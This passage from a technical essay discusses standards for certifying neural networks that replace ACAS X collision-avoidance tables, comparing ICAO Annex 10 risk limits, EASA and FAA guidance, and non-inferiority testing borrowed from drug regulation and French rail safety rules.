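Authorities had used similar comparisons to judge changes to TCAS itself. Version 7.1 corrected two faults in version 7.0. The earlier version had failed to reverse an advisory when it should have, which contributed to the Überlingen collision. It also issued an instruction to "adjust vertical speed", and crews often responded by manoeuvring in the wrong direction.

EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) put the combined risk from the TCAS faults it covers at 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours, or one every three years in European airspace. That was above the tolerable rate. This is an absolute test because it compares the risk with a fixed limit instead of with another system's risk. A network exactly as safe as the table it replaces would fail such a test if the table did.

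The tests compared the new version, 7.1, with version 7.0. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a model of US airspace. When both aircraft followed their advisories, the risk ratio was 1.61 per cent with version 7.0 and 1.59 per cent with version 7.1. The new reversal logic was meant for encounters in which one crew does not follow its advisory, so this result is mainly useful for showing no sign of harm when both crews do. In a separate evaluation with more than eight million encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory explicitly asked whether the new logic caused such harm.

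The same approach would suit a network. Its developers could report separate results for intruders that are unequipped, those that ignore their advisories, and those that follow them.

Overall risk can also count against a change that fixes a known fault. Kuchar (2006) examined encounters in which the intruder is already close and approaching slowly. TCAS could induce an NMAC in these encounters because it misestimated the time available. Several proposed changes greatly improved its performance in some of them, but Kuchar did not recommend the changes, because the risk ratios over all encounters did not support them. He remained concerned about the fault, and the ACAS X prototype later tested by Kouskoulas and colleagues failed in the same kind of encounter.

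A new version may also achieve little unless most aircraft adopt it. In *CRD to NPA 2010-03* (2010), a response to comments on a proposed rule, the European regulator EASA concluded that voluntary adoption of version 7.1 would bring only limited safety gains. Annex 10 later required that, from 2017, all units have version 7.1's ability to detect when their own aircraft is not following an advisory.

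### The limits in Annex 10

Annex 10 also limits how much risk a collision-avoidance system may leave. The limits are risk ratios for three situations, and the commonly quoted values are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.04. The table compares them with estimates for TCAS from Katz, Moss and colleagues and from Kuchar and Drumm:

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio | Estimate for TCAS |
|---|---|---|
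| has no collision-avoidance system | 0.18 | about 0.13 |
| has one but does not respond | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| has the same system and responds | 0.04 | about 0.02 |

The estimates come from different encounter models, so the comparison is only rough. ICAO specifies the encounter model, sensor errors and pilot response for the official test. For example, the simulated distance measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 50 feet, and the intruder reports its altitude in steps of 100 feet.

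The limits are fixed numbers that a new system has to meet whatever its predecessor achieved. But ICAO based them on the performance of TCAS version 7.1, so every new system is indirectly compared with that one. ICAO has also adjusted other requirements to fit existing equipment. While preparing the rules for ACAS X, its experts found that the permitted rate of false tracks (radar tracks that do not match a real aircraft) was wrong for existing systems. For one type of transponder, they proposed raising the limit from one in a million to one in a thousand.

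A network could meet the limits and still be less safe than the table it replaces. Suppose that, when both aircraft have the system and respond, ACAS Xa has a risk ratio of 0.013, which is 20 per cent below the TCAS figure. A network version could then have three times as many NMACs as the table and remain below the limit of 0.04.

The limits also apply only to ACAS II, the class of systems that give vertical advisories. Most published networks imitate the turning logic of ACAS Xu, which this test does not cover.

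The test also leaves out mixed fleets. If the intruder responds, the simulation gives it the same logic as the other aircraft. An aircraft with a network would therefore meet unequipped aircraft, unresponsive aircraft and aircraft with the same network, but never one that uses the table to respond. A note in the annex calls for developers to demonstrate "with a high degree of confidence" that alternative designs do not make other designs perform worse, but notes in ICAO documents are explanatory and do not have the force of a standard.

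Another provision, directly relevant to learned systems, is that performance must not deteriorate abruptly when altitude errors, the mix of encounters or pilots' responses differ from the standard assumptions. Developers of a network would have to vary these conditions in simulation, because the rate at which the network agrees with the table at grid points does not measure their effects.

The annex also restricts individual advisories. In an encounter, a system may reverse its advisory for inadequate predicted separation only once per intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer needed a similar restriction to prove their VerticalCAS networks safe when pilots respond slowly. A system must also not recommend a manoeuvre more likely to reduce separation than to increase it, given the intruder's likely paths. The public ACAS Xu network that turns its aircraft into the path of an overtaking intruder seems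 to break this rule, at least if the intruder is likely to fly straight on.

### What a manufacturer has to match

ICAO refers manufacturers to detailed standards that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish jointly. DO-385 (ED-256 in Europe) covers ACAS Xa, and DO-386 (ED-275) covers ACAS Xu.

The simplest way to conform is to use the published tables. With TCAS, each manufacturer had to turn a complex set of rules into software. Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that ACAS X manufacturers can instead look up the scores in a supplied table and update the logic by loading a new one. Different manufacturers' units should then behave alike. That was already the aim with TCAS II, whose four vendors all used the same collision-avoidance and coordination logic, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*.

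The standards may also allow other methods. GlobalSpec describes the Xu standard as containing "prescriptive and suggested" algorithms, along with bench tests of the collision-avoidance logic. A manufacturer could replace a suggested algorithm if the equipment still performed as required. If the table lookup is prescriptive, a network would count as a deviation even if it produced the same outputs. EUROCAE's promise of "maximum freedom" for manufacturers suggests that outputs matter more than how the software stores its numbers, but an authority would have to confirm that for a network.

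Bench tests alone could not establish that a network matches the table. Suppose a test compares the two on 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and allows no differences. A network that disagrees with the table in 2 per cent of decisions would almost certainly fail, but one that disagrees in one decision out of 100,000 would pass 99 per cent of the time. That network would still give the wrong advisory in about 4,500 of the 449 million states in the tables that Boniol and colleagues used.

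The outputs also depend on how the system reads the table. Katz and colleagues state that ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points. If a test does the same, a network that rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point could fail even if it reproduced every stored advisory.

When there are several intruders, ACAS X, in their account, finds each advisory's lowest score for any intruder and picks the advisory for which that lowest score is highest. This is easier for a network to reproduce than a sum of scores. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the lowest score is also wrong by at most ε, however many intruders there are:

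$$\left|\min_i Q_{\text{network}}(s_i,a)-\min_i Q_{\text{table}}(s_i,a)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

The network then always chooses the table's advisory when that advisory's score leads the next best by more than 2ε, even with many intruders. Under this rule, the network and the table would both turn right in the earlier example, where adding the scores made them turn in opposite directions. Developers therefore need to know which rule the standard prescribes before they can determine how accurate the network's scores must be.

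ACAS Xu also has a separate table for coordinating turns. After choosing its own advisory, one aircraft uses this table to decide whether to tell the other not to turn left or not to turn right. The correct message depends on how the aircraft meet. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. A network that replaces only the turning table leaves the coordination table in place, so developers would have to check that the network still works with it.

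### Equivalent level of safety

US regulations allow the FAA to approve a design that does not literally meet a requirement if other features compensate and provide an "equivalent level of safety". Section 21.618 of the federal aviation regulations applies the same principle to technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. A manufacturer who wants to deviate from such a standard must show that other factors or design features compensate.

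The regulation does not set a margin or a statistical test, so the judgement depends largely on which comparison the FAA accepts. If a network had the same NMAC rate as TCAS version 7.1, and the table-based ACAS Xa had 20 per cent fewer NMACs than TCAS, the network would have 25 per cent more than the table. It could be a satisfactory successor to TCAS II but would hardly be equivalent to the ACAS X standard it was meant to implement.

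For a network, the compensating feature could be a safety net that supplies the table's advisory wherever the network's differs, a final check that replaces unsafe advisories, or evidence from simulations that the differences do no harm. The safety net is the easiest to justify because it removes all differences at the grid points.

European rules are similarly flexible. EASA's draft amendments to its requirements for collision-avoidance systems keep the performance requirement separate from the "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one recognized way to meet a requirement. A manufacturer may propose another way.

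### What authorities ask of learned components

A network that met the collision-avoidance standard would still face a second set of questions, about how its developers trained it and how they know what it has learned. The rules for this are unfinished:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people | published in 2024 |
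| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and more automation | released for comment in June 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation | proposal, with a second one planned for 2026 |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | plan for developing methods and policy | published in July 2024 |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard AS6983 | development and certification process | still forthcoming in mid-2026 |

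The concept papers are guidance that does not bind manufacturers. NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards formal rules. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the NPA follows the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and a second proposal is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The collision-avoidance networks are fixed, which should make them easier to approve because the network that engineers test is the one that flies.

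EASA's Issue 02 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. A network that advises an airline pilot would probably fall into one of these levels, but one that steers an uncrewed aircraft might not. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3, or "advanced automation", where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. The guidance may therefore be less settled for uncrewed aircraft, which most of these networks are meant for. The ten-week comment period on Issue 03 should have ended by mid-September 2026, but no final version appears to be public yet.

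Existing software standards are also difficult to apply. They grade software by the consequences of failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (none). Christensen and colleagues report that developers have reconciled machine learning with these standards only up to level C, and only for selected uses, such as recognizing runway signs. The same researchers consider a wrong ACAS X advisory potentially catastrophic.

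### Does EASA require fully correct outputs?

Christensen and colleagues describe EASA's requirements in two different ways. In the abstract, they write that EASA's guidelines require fully correct outputs at every grid point. In the introduction, they write that safety nets exceed EASA's requirements because they have built-in protection against wrong outputs. But such protection could hardly exceed the requirements if EASA already required every output to be correct.

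The objectives they list support the second account. Under LM-04, developers are expected to provide a quantifiable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Such a limit would be unnecessary if EASA accepted only networks that never make an error. Christensen and colleagues call their zero-error result "a strictly stronger claim".

They also point out that EASA acknowledges how loose the theoretical limits usually are for large networks. A simple limit of this kind is

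$$e_{\text{new}}\le e_{\text{training}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where e is the error rate, k the number of bits needed to store the network's weights, n the number of independent training examples and δ the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Each HorizontalCAS network has about 21,000 weights of 32 bits and 53,792 training points. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula allows the error rate on new inputs to be up to 209 percentage points higher than in training. Since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, the limit is useless here, even if one treats the grid points as a random sample.

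Tests on new inputs give a much tighter limit. If a network agrees with the table in a million randomly drawn situations, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3 in a million. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical tests are not enough because no finite sample covers every possible input. They are right if the requirement is perfect agreement, but their argument doesn't rule out a requirement that permits a small error rate. EASA may well want other evidence too.

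The demand for full agreement comes from two other objectives, LM-10 and IMP-11, and from the requirement Christensen and colleagues chose for the system. Under LM-10, developers must verify the trained network against its requirements, and under IMP-11, they must do the same for the version that runs in the finished system. Christensen and colleagues required the system to give the table's advisory for every state on the grid, so a single wrong advisory is a failure. With a different requirement, such as keeping every advisory within a proved safe region, a network could meet the same objectives without matching the table. EASA would still have to accept that requirement, and for a system with a published standard it might well insist on the standard's outputs.

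The proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for limits derived before testing and one for limits established afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect their complete check of the grid to satisfy the second objective, but concede that theoretical limits are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks.

Their system would not be ready for approval even if it matched the table completely. They assume that the two aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres, but Annex 10 requires an advisory to be compatible with the messages exchanged with an intruder that has its own collision-avoidance system. Their networks learn only the best advisory, so if a message rules that advisory out, the system has no second choice.

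## What standard of non-inferiority fits?

For a network that sometimes departs from the table, the best standard is overall non-inferiority, with separate limits on induced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and on the risk in each kind of encounter. Non-inferiority means evidence that a new system is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the testers fix in advance. An overall test alone could accept a network that is much more dangerous in one kind of encounter and slightly safer in the rest. Requiring identical advisories would reject networks that are just as safe as the table.

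### The test and how to read it

The quantity to test is the network's NMAC probability divided by the table's. With a margin m, the network passes if the evidence shows, with a stated confidence, that

$$\frac{P_{\text{network}}}{P_{\text{table}}} < 1+m$$

The testers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio and check that its upper end is below 1 + m. With a 10 per cent margin, a network with exactly 10 per cent more NMACs than the table would pass only 2.5 per cent of the time.

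For Julian and colleagues' final array of small networks, the approximate interval was 0.92 to 1.06. That passes a 10 per cent margin, because 1.06 is below 1.10, but fails a 5 per cent margin. The failure means only that 10 million encounters were too few to rule out the array having 5 per cent more NMACs than the table. In a study of that size, even a network exactly as safe as the table would fail the 5 per cent test about three times in four.

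A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker, because it means only that the interval includes 1. The array trained without the penalty on clear of conflict had an interval of 0.99 to 1.14. Its difference from the table was not significant, yet it could have had 14 per cent more NMACs and would fail both margins. The less data there is, the easier it is to find no significant difference. If 100,000 encounters produced 15 NMACs with the table and 25 with a network, the interval would run from 0.88 to 3.2, so the difference would not be significant even though the network might have three times as many NMACs.

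In a very long simulation, a network can pass even though it is almost certainly worse than the table. If 60 million encounters produced 9,000 NMACs with the table and 9,400 with the network, the interval would be 1.01 to 1.08, which is entirely above 1 but within a 10 per cent margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) says that a drug can likewise meet the standard even though the trial shows it to be inferior.

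The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the choice. Julian and colleagues set no margin, so their array did not pass a 10 per cent test, although its result would have been good enough for one. A real test would require fixing the margin first and then flying new encounters.

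### How many encounters a test needs

If each system flies its own random encounters and the two are equally safe, the number of encounters needed for each is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{p\,[\ln(1+m)]^2}$$

where p is the NMAC probability. The 1.96 keeps the chance of passing a network that is right at the margin to 2.5 per cent, and the 1.28 gives an equally safe network a 90 per cent chance of passing. With 1.5 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, a 10 per cent margin takes about 15 million encounters per system and a 5 per cent margin about 59 million.

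The test depends on the number of NMACs and needs about 2,300 per system for the wider margin and 8,800 for the narrower one. Testers can collect them faster with a weighted set of encounters that concentrates on near misses.

The number of encounters needed also depends on the true difference between the systems. With the 10 per cent margin, a network with 3 per cent fewer NMACs than the table would need only about 9 million encounters. One with 5 per cent more would need about 63 million, because its true difference from the table is already half the margin.

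Flying both systems through the same encounters, with the same sensor errors, can reduce these numbers a great deal, because only the encounters that end differently count. Let a be the number of encounters that end in an NMAC with both systems, b the number that do so only with the network, and c the number that do so only with the table. The interval for the ratio is then roughly

$$\frac{a+b}{a+c}\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{(a+b)(a+c)}}\right)$$

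If b and c are small compared with a, the interval is narrow. For two equally safe systems, the required number of encounters shrinks in proportion to the share of NMACs that they don't have in common:

| Share of each system's NMACs that the other also has | Encounters for a 10% margin | Encounters for a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| separate encounters for each system | 15 million | 59 million |
| half | 8 million | 29 million |
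| two-thirds | 5 million | 20 million |
| nine-tenths | 1.5 million | 6 million |

If about two-thirds of the NMACs in the larger study by Julian and colleagues happened with both systems, as in the earlier example, the upper end of the final array's interval would be about 1.03, so the array would pass a 5 per cent margin as well.

### What more encounters cannot fix

Running more encounters reduces random error but doesn't correct a wrong encounter model. The hypothetical network described earlier does worse than the table only when an intruder overtakes. Overall, it has 3 per cent fewer NMACs than the table if 10 per cent of encounters are overtakes, but 10 per cent more if 26 per cent are. If the testers' model put the share at 10 per cent when it was really 26, running a billion encounters would only make them more confident in the wrong conclusion that the network has fewer NMACs.

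Drug trials have a similar weakness. They often compare a new drug with an established one and no placebo, so they depend on the established drug working as well as it did in earlier trials. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption and considers the uncertainty about it largely unquantifiable, since patients and their other treatments change over the years. Air traffic changes too, but testers can vary the encounter model in simulation and report how different the traffic would have to be before the network failed. In the example, the network fails when 26 per cent of intruders are overtaking.

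A test can also obscure differences. Suppose the table has 1,100 NMACs in a set of encounters, and no system could have prevented 1,000 of them. A network that has the same 1,000 and another 150 has only 4.5 per cent more NMACs in total than the table, but 50 per cent more preventable ones. Careless drug trials obscure differences similarly. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent.

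*Through the looking glass*, an article on such trials, explains why this is a particular problem for non-inferiority. A trial meant to show that a drug is better will probably fail if it can't detect differences, but a non-inferiority trial may pass the drug for that reason. The European Medicines Agency considers adding a third group of patients on placebo the best scientific remedy, though often an unethical one.

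That objection does not apply to simulated aircraft. Testers can run every encounter a third time without any collision-avoidance system, which also lets them separate the NMACs a system induces from those it fails to resolve. They can also include a deliberately bad network to check that the simulation detects it. In the study by Julian and colleagues, the first array served this purpose by accident, because the simulation clearly showed that it increased NMACs by 25 per cent.

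### Where drug margins come from

The FDA distinguishes two limits on how much less effective a new drug can be than an established one. M1 is the whole benefit of the established drug, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. A new drug that falls short of the established one by less than M1 does at least some good. M2 is the largest shortfall that doctors would accept, and is usually smaller than M1.

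The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug streptokinase had reduced the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

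The same rule would be far too lenient for collision avoidance. TCAS prevents about 98 per cent of NMACs when both aircraft carry it and both pilots comply, so a replacement that kept half of that benefit would have about 25 times as many NMACs. The European Medicines Agency notes that, in general, a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. A replacement with 10 per cent more NMACs than TCAS would keep 99.8 per cent of the benefit.

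Practical limits also influence drug margins. The FDA says that M2 is often half of M1 at least partly because a smaller margin would make trials impractically large. This practice is hard to reconcile with a 1995 US policy statement, quoted in the same guidance, that new treatments for life-threatening diseases must be as effective as those already approved. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a margin because it is achievable. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, the agency wants the testers to say so. Developers of collision-avoidance networks have less reason to ask for a wide margin, because simulating an encounter costs much less than enrolling a patient.

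Some statisticians would drop M2. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, called the choice of M2 subjective and argued that a new drug should only have to beat placebo. A similar argument applies to networks. If an aircraft's computer can't hold the turning table, the alternative may be no turning logic at all, and a network with 10 per cent more NMACs than the table would still be a large improvement. But the argument is weaker where the system needs only the best advisory, because decision diagrams can then store an exact copy.

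The two agencies also differ on whether a new drug's other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows this, for instance if the drug has fewer serious side effects. The European draft requires developers to demonstrate such advantages, not just assume them when planning the trial, and the agency then weighs them against any loss. A network's lower memory use is easy to demonstrate, but someone still has to decide how many extra NMACs it justifies.

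The European draft covers drug safety, which the FDA's guidance leaves out, and calls for a margin that represents an acceptable increase in risk. An aviation authority could express a margin the same way. If aircraft with the table collided once in 100 million flight hours, and collisions rose in proportion to NMACs, a 10 per cent margin would allow one extra collision in a billion hours. Authorities and the public can judge a figure like that more easily than a percentage.

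### When each replacement is slightly worse

A margin that is acceptable for one replacement may not be acceptable for a series of them. If each new version has 10 per cent more NMACs than the one before and becomes the reference for the next, the eighth replacement has more than twice as many as the original. At 5 per cent, the number more than doubles by the fifteenth replacement. Medical researchers call this drift bio-creep.

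Medical devices are open to it because manufacturers can bring many of them to market in the United States by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. They often do this without a clinical trial. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a device can be several steps removed from any that was tested thoroughly.

Trials don't necessarily prevent drift. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that it can happen when manufacturers compare new stents or heart valves only with earlier ones. Some of these trials allowed the new device to carry more than 1.5 times the risk of a bad outcome. The review also describes a stent-like scaffold that the body gradually absorbs. Its designers expected fewer late blood clots and a shorter course of medication, and several trials found it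 non-inferior for early complications. The expected advantages then did not appear, or the scaffold did worse than ordinary stents.

Copies can add to the drift. *Licensing of Generic Medicines* considers a drug that was slightly less effective than its predecessor but still non-inferior, and a generic copy that the body absorbs slightly less well. Each difference is within its own limit, but nobody has compared the generic with the predecessor. The same could happen if engineers approved a network as non-inferior to the table and then compressed the network.

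It is hard to say how often drug trials let worse treatments through. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate results under different assumptions. If 69 per cent of the new treatments were worse than the standard ones, about 52 per cent of those that passed would be worse. If half were worse, 36 per cent of those that passed would be. The result depends on those assumptions, and "worse" includes differences too small to matter, but the margins evidently filter out only some of the worse treatments.

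A 10 per cent margin would have the same weakness for networks. In a test with 15 million separate encounters per system, a network with 5 per cent more NMACs than the table would pass about 36 per cent of the time. Developers who trained many networks and submitted each promising one would probably pass the test with such a network eventually.

One remedy is to keep comparing each new candidate with the original. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, recommends that margins reflect the reference drug's own placebo trials as well as its results in a later comparison. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids a chain of comparisons by testing all the candidates, which are different lengths of treatment, in a single trial. Both remedies are easy for collision avoidance. Engineers can store the original table indefinitely and test every new version against it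 on the same encounters. If they improve the table, the improved one should become the reference, or later versions could lose the improvement and still pass.

### "At least equivalent overall" on French railways

French law applies a comparative standard called GAME, from the French for "overall at least equivalent", to metros, trams and some railways. A new system, or a change to an existing one, must keep overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties at least as high as the existing level or that of comparable systems. The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) sets the same requirement for local rail services.

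The word "overall" could allow almost any trade-off, so the supervising authority limits which ones developers may make. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) separates collective accidents, such as derailments and collisions, from individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. Developers may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents with a lower risk of individual ones. They also may not count the road accidents avoided when people switch from cars to the new line, because that would gradually lower the standard for rail. But they may compensate for a weakness in one part of the system with a better safeguard elsewhere.

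The 2003 version of the rule, which STRMTG quotes in an earlier guide, referred only to existing levels of safety. The current version for metros and trams also takes account of advances in good engineering practice, so the reference is supposed to rise over time.

Developers may demonstrate a system's safety by listing how it differs from a reference system instead of proving everything again. STRMTG requires the list to be complete and the reference to have a good operating record. A network's developers could list every difference at the table's grid points by running the network on each one. But the early ACAS Xu table would be a poor reference because it was a prototype with no record in regular service. STRMTG also considers a purely numerical demonstration unsuitable for a whole transport system, though it may be the best method for a single function. Choosing an advisory is a single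 function, so a numerical demonstration may suit it.

STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) extends the approach to automated road vehicles. Their developers must also analyse each route separately, because each has its own risks. If no comparable system exists, they can carry out a dedicated safety study instead. An authority could similarly ask an operator of slow drones to test a network on encounters typical of the operator's airspace.

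### Five standards on the same evidence

The table below applies five possible standards to three systems. The exact copy gives the same advisory as the table it replaces in every situation. The final array is Julian and colleagues', judged as if they had fixed a 10 per cent margin beforehand. The invented network has 3 per cent fewer NMACs overall but twice as many with overtaking intruders, and is judged as if its testers had run enough encounters to be sure of this.

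| Standard | Exact copy | Final array | Invented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical advisories | accept | reject | reject |
| No worse in any kind of encounter | accept | unknown, no results by kind | reject |
| Non-inferior overall | accept | accept | accept |
| Non-inferior overall, with limits on induced NMACs and on each kind of encounter | accept | unknown, no results by kind or for induced NMACs | reject |
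| Absolute risk target | accept if the table meets it | unknown, no risk ratio | accept if the table meets it |

Damour and colleagues and Christensen and colleagues defend requiring the network to give the same advisories as the table. This standard doesn't depend on an encounter model and can't lead to drift, a gradual loss of safety over successive replacements. But it wrongly rejects networks whose differences from the table do no harm, perhaps including the single large network that Julian and colleagues tested. It also allows every fault in the table to carry over to the network.

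A rule that the network must be no worse in any kind of encounter would protect everyone, including operators with unusual traffic. Taken literally, the rule allows no margin, and nobody could satisfy it by simulation. A network exactly as safe as the table would pass only 2.5 per cent of the time, however many encounters the testers ran. Even a 10 per cent margin for each kind is hard to meet. Suppose there are 20 kinds with equal numbers of NMACs. If an equally safe network had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, it would pass all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 90 per cent would take about 600 million separate encounters per system.

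The rule could also block large improvements. If every encounter counted as its own kind, the rule would have rejected the European amendment to TCAS, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory found to prevent far more NMACs than it added. Apparently nobody defends such a strict version for collision avoidance. STRMTG's ban on trading collective accidents against individual ones is based on a similar concern, but uses only two broad categories.

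Overall non-inferiority is the standard method for drugs, and aviation authorities relied on a similar comparison of averages for ACAS Xa, apparently without a formal margin. The method is simple and accepts networks that differ harmlessly from the table. Because it compares averages, it passes the invented network despite the doubled risk from overtaking intruders. It would also pass a network with the same total number of NMACs as the table but three times as many induced ones. If the study is too small, it wrongly rejects good networks.

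An absolute target limits risk without reference to the table. ICAO's limits on risk ratios work this way, and the European Commission's (2013) regulation on railway risk assessment also allows explicit risk estimates to be judged against acceptance criteria. Such a target keeps safety from drifting below a fixed level and leaves room for designs that don't imitate the table. But it could accept a network with several times the table's NMACs if the table is well inside the limit, or reject a network that improves on the table if the table is outside the limit.

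An absolute target also depends more on the encounter model. If the model makes every encounter twice as dangerous for both systems, the estimated risk doubles but the ratio between network and table stays the same. The FDA similarly reports that, for drugs, ratios tend to be more stable than absolute differences when the underlying risk varies between patient groups.

Non-inferiority with limits keeps the advantages of the overall test and restricts the increases in risk that an average can hide. An authority might allow at most 5 per cent more NMACs overall, 10 per cent more induced NMACs and 25 per cent more in any one kind of encounter. With 20 equally large kinds, an equally safe network would need about 110 million separate encounters per system to have a 90 per cent chance of passing the test for every kind, or roughly 37 million paired encounters if two-thirds of the NMACs are common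 to both systems. Testing the limit on induced NMACs might need more encounters if the table induces very few. Because the network has to pass every test, adding tests makes it harder for a bad network to pass by luck.

No authority seems to have adopted this combination for collision-avoidance networks, though parts of it have precedents. Annex 10 sets separate limits for three kinds of intruder. The European Medicines Agency doesn't approve a drug just because it met its margin, and also considers the drug's safety and the quality of the trial.

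A good network can still fail the standard if it is 30 per cent worse in one rare kind of encounter, even if it is much better in all the others. The authority would then have to decide whether that kind of encounter matters enough to keep the limit. It should define the kinds of encounter before anyone sees the results, because developers could otherwise group a dangerous kind with a safer one.

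The standard can also miss a dangerous situation that is too rare to affect the count for any kind of encounter, such as the collision Bak and Tran found at fairly ordinary speeds. So developers would also need to run a backward search on both systems and explain any collision that occurs only with the network.
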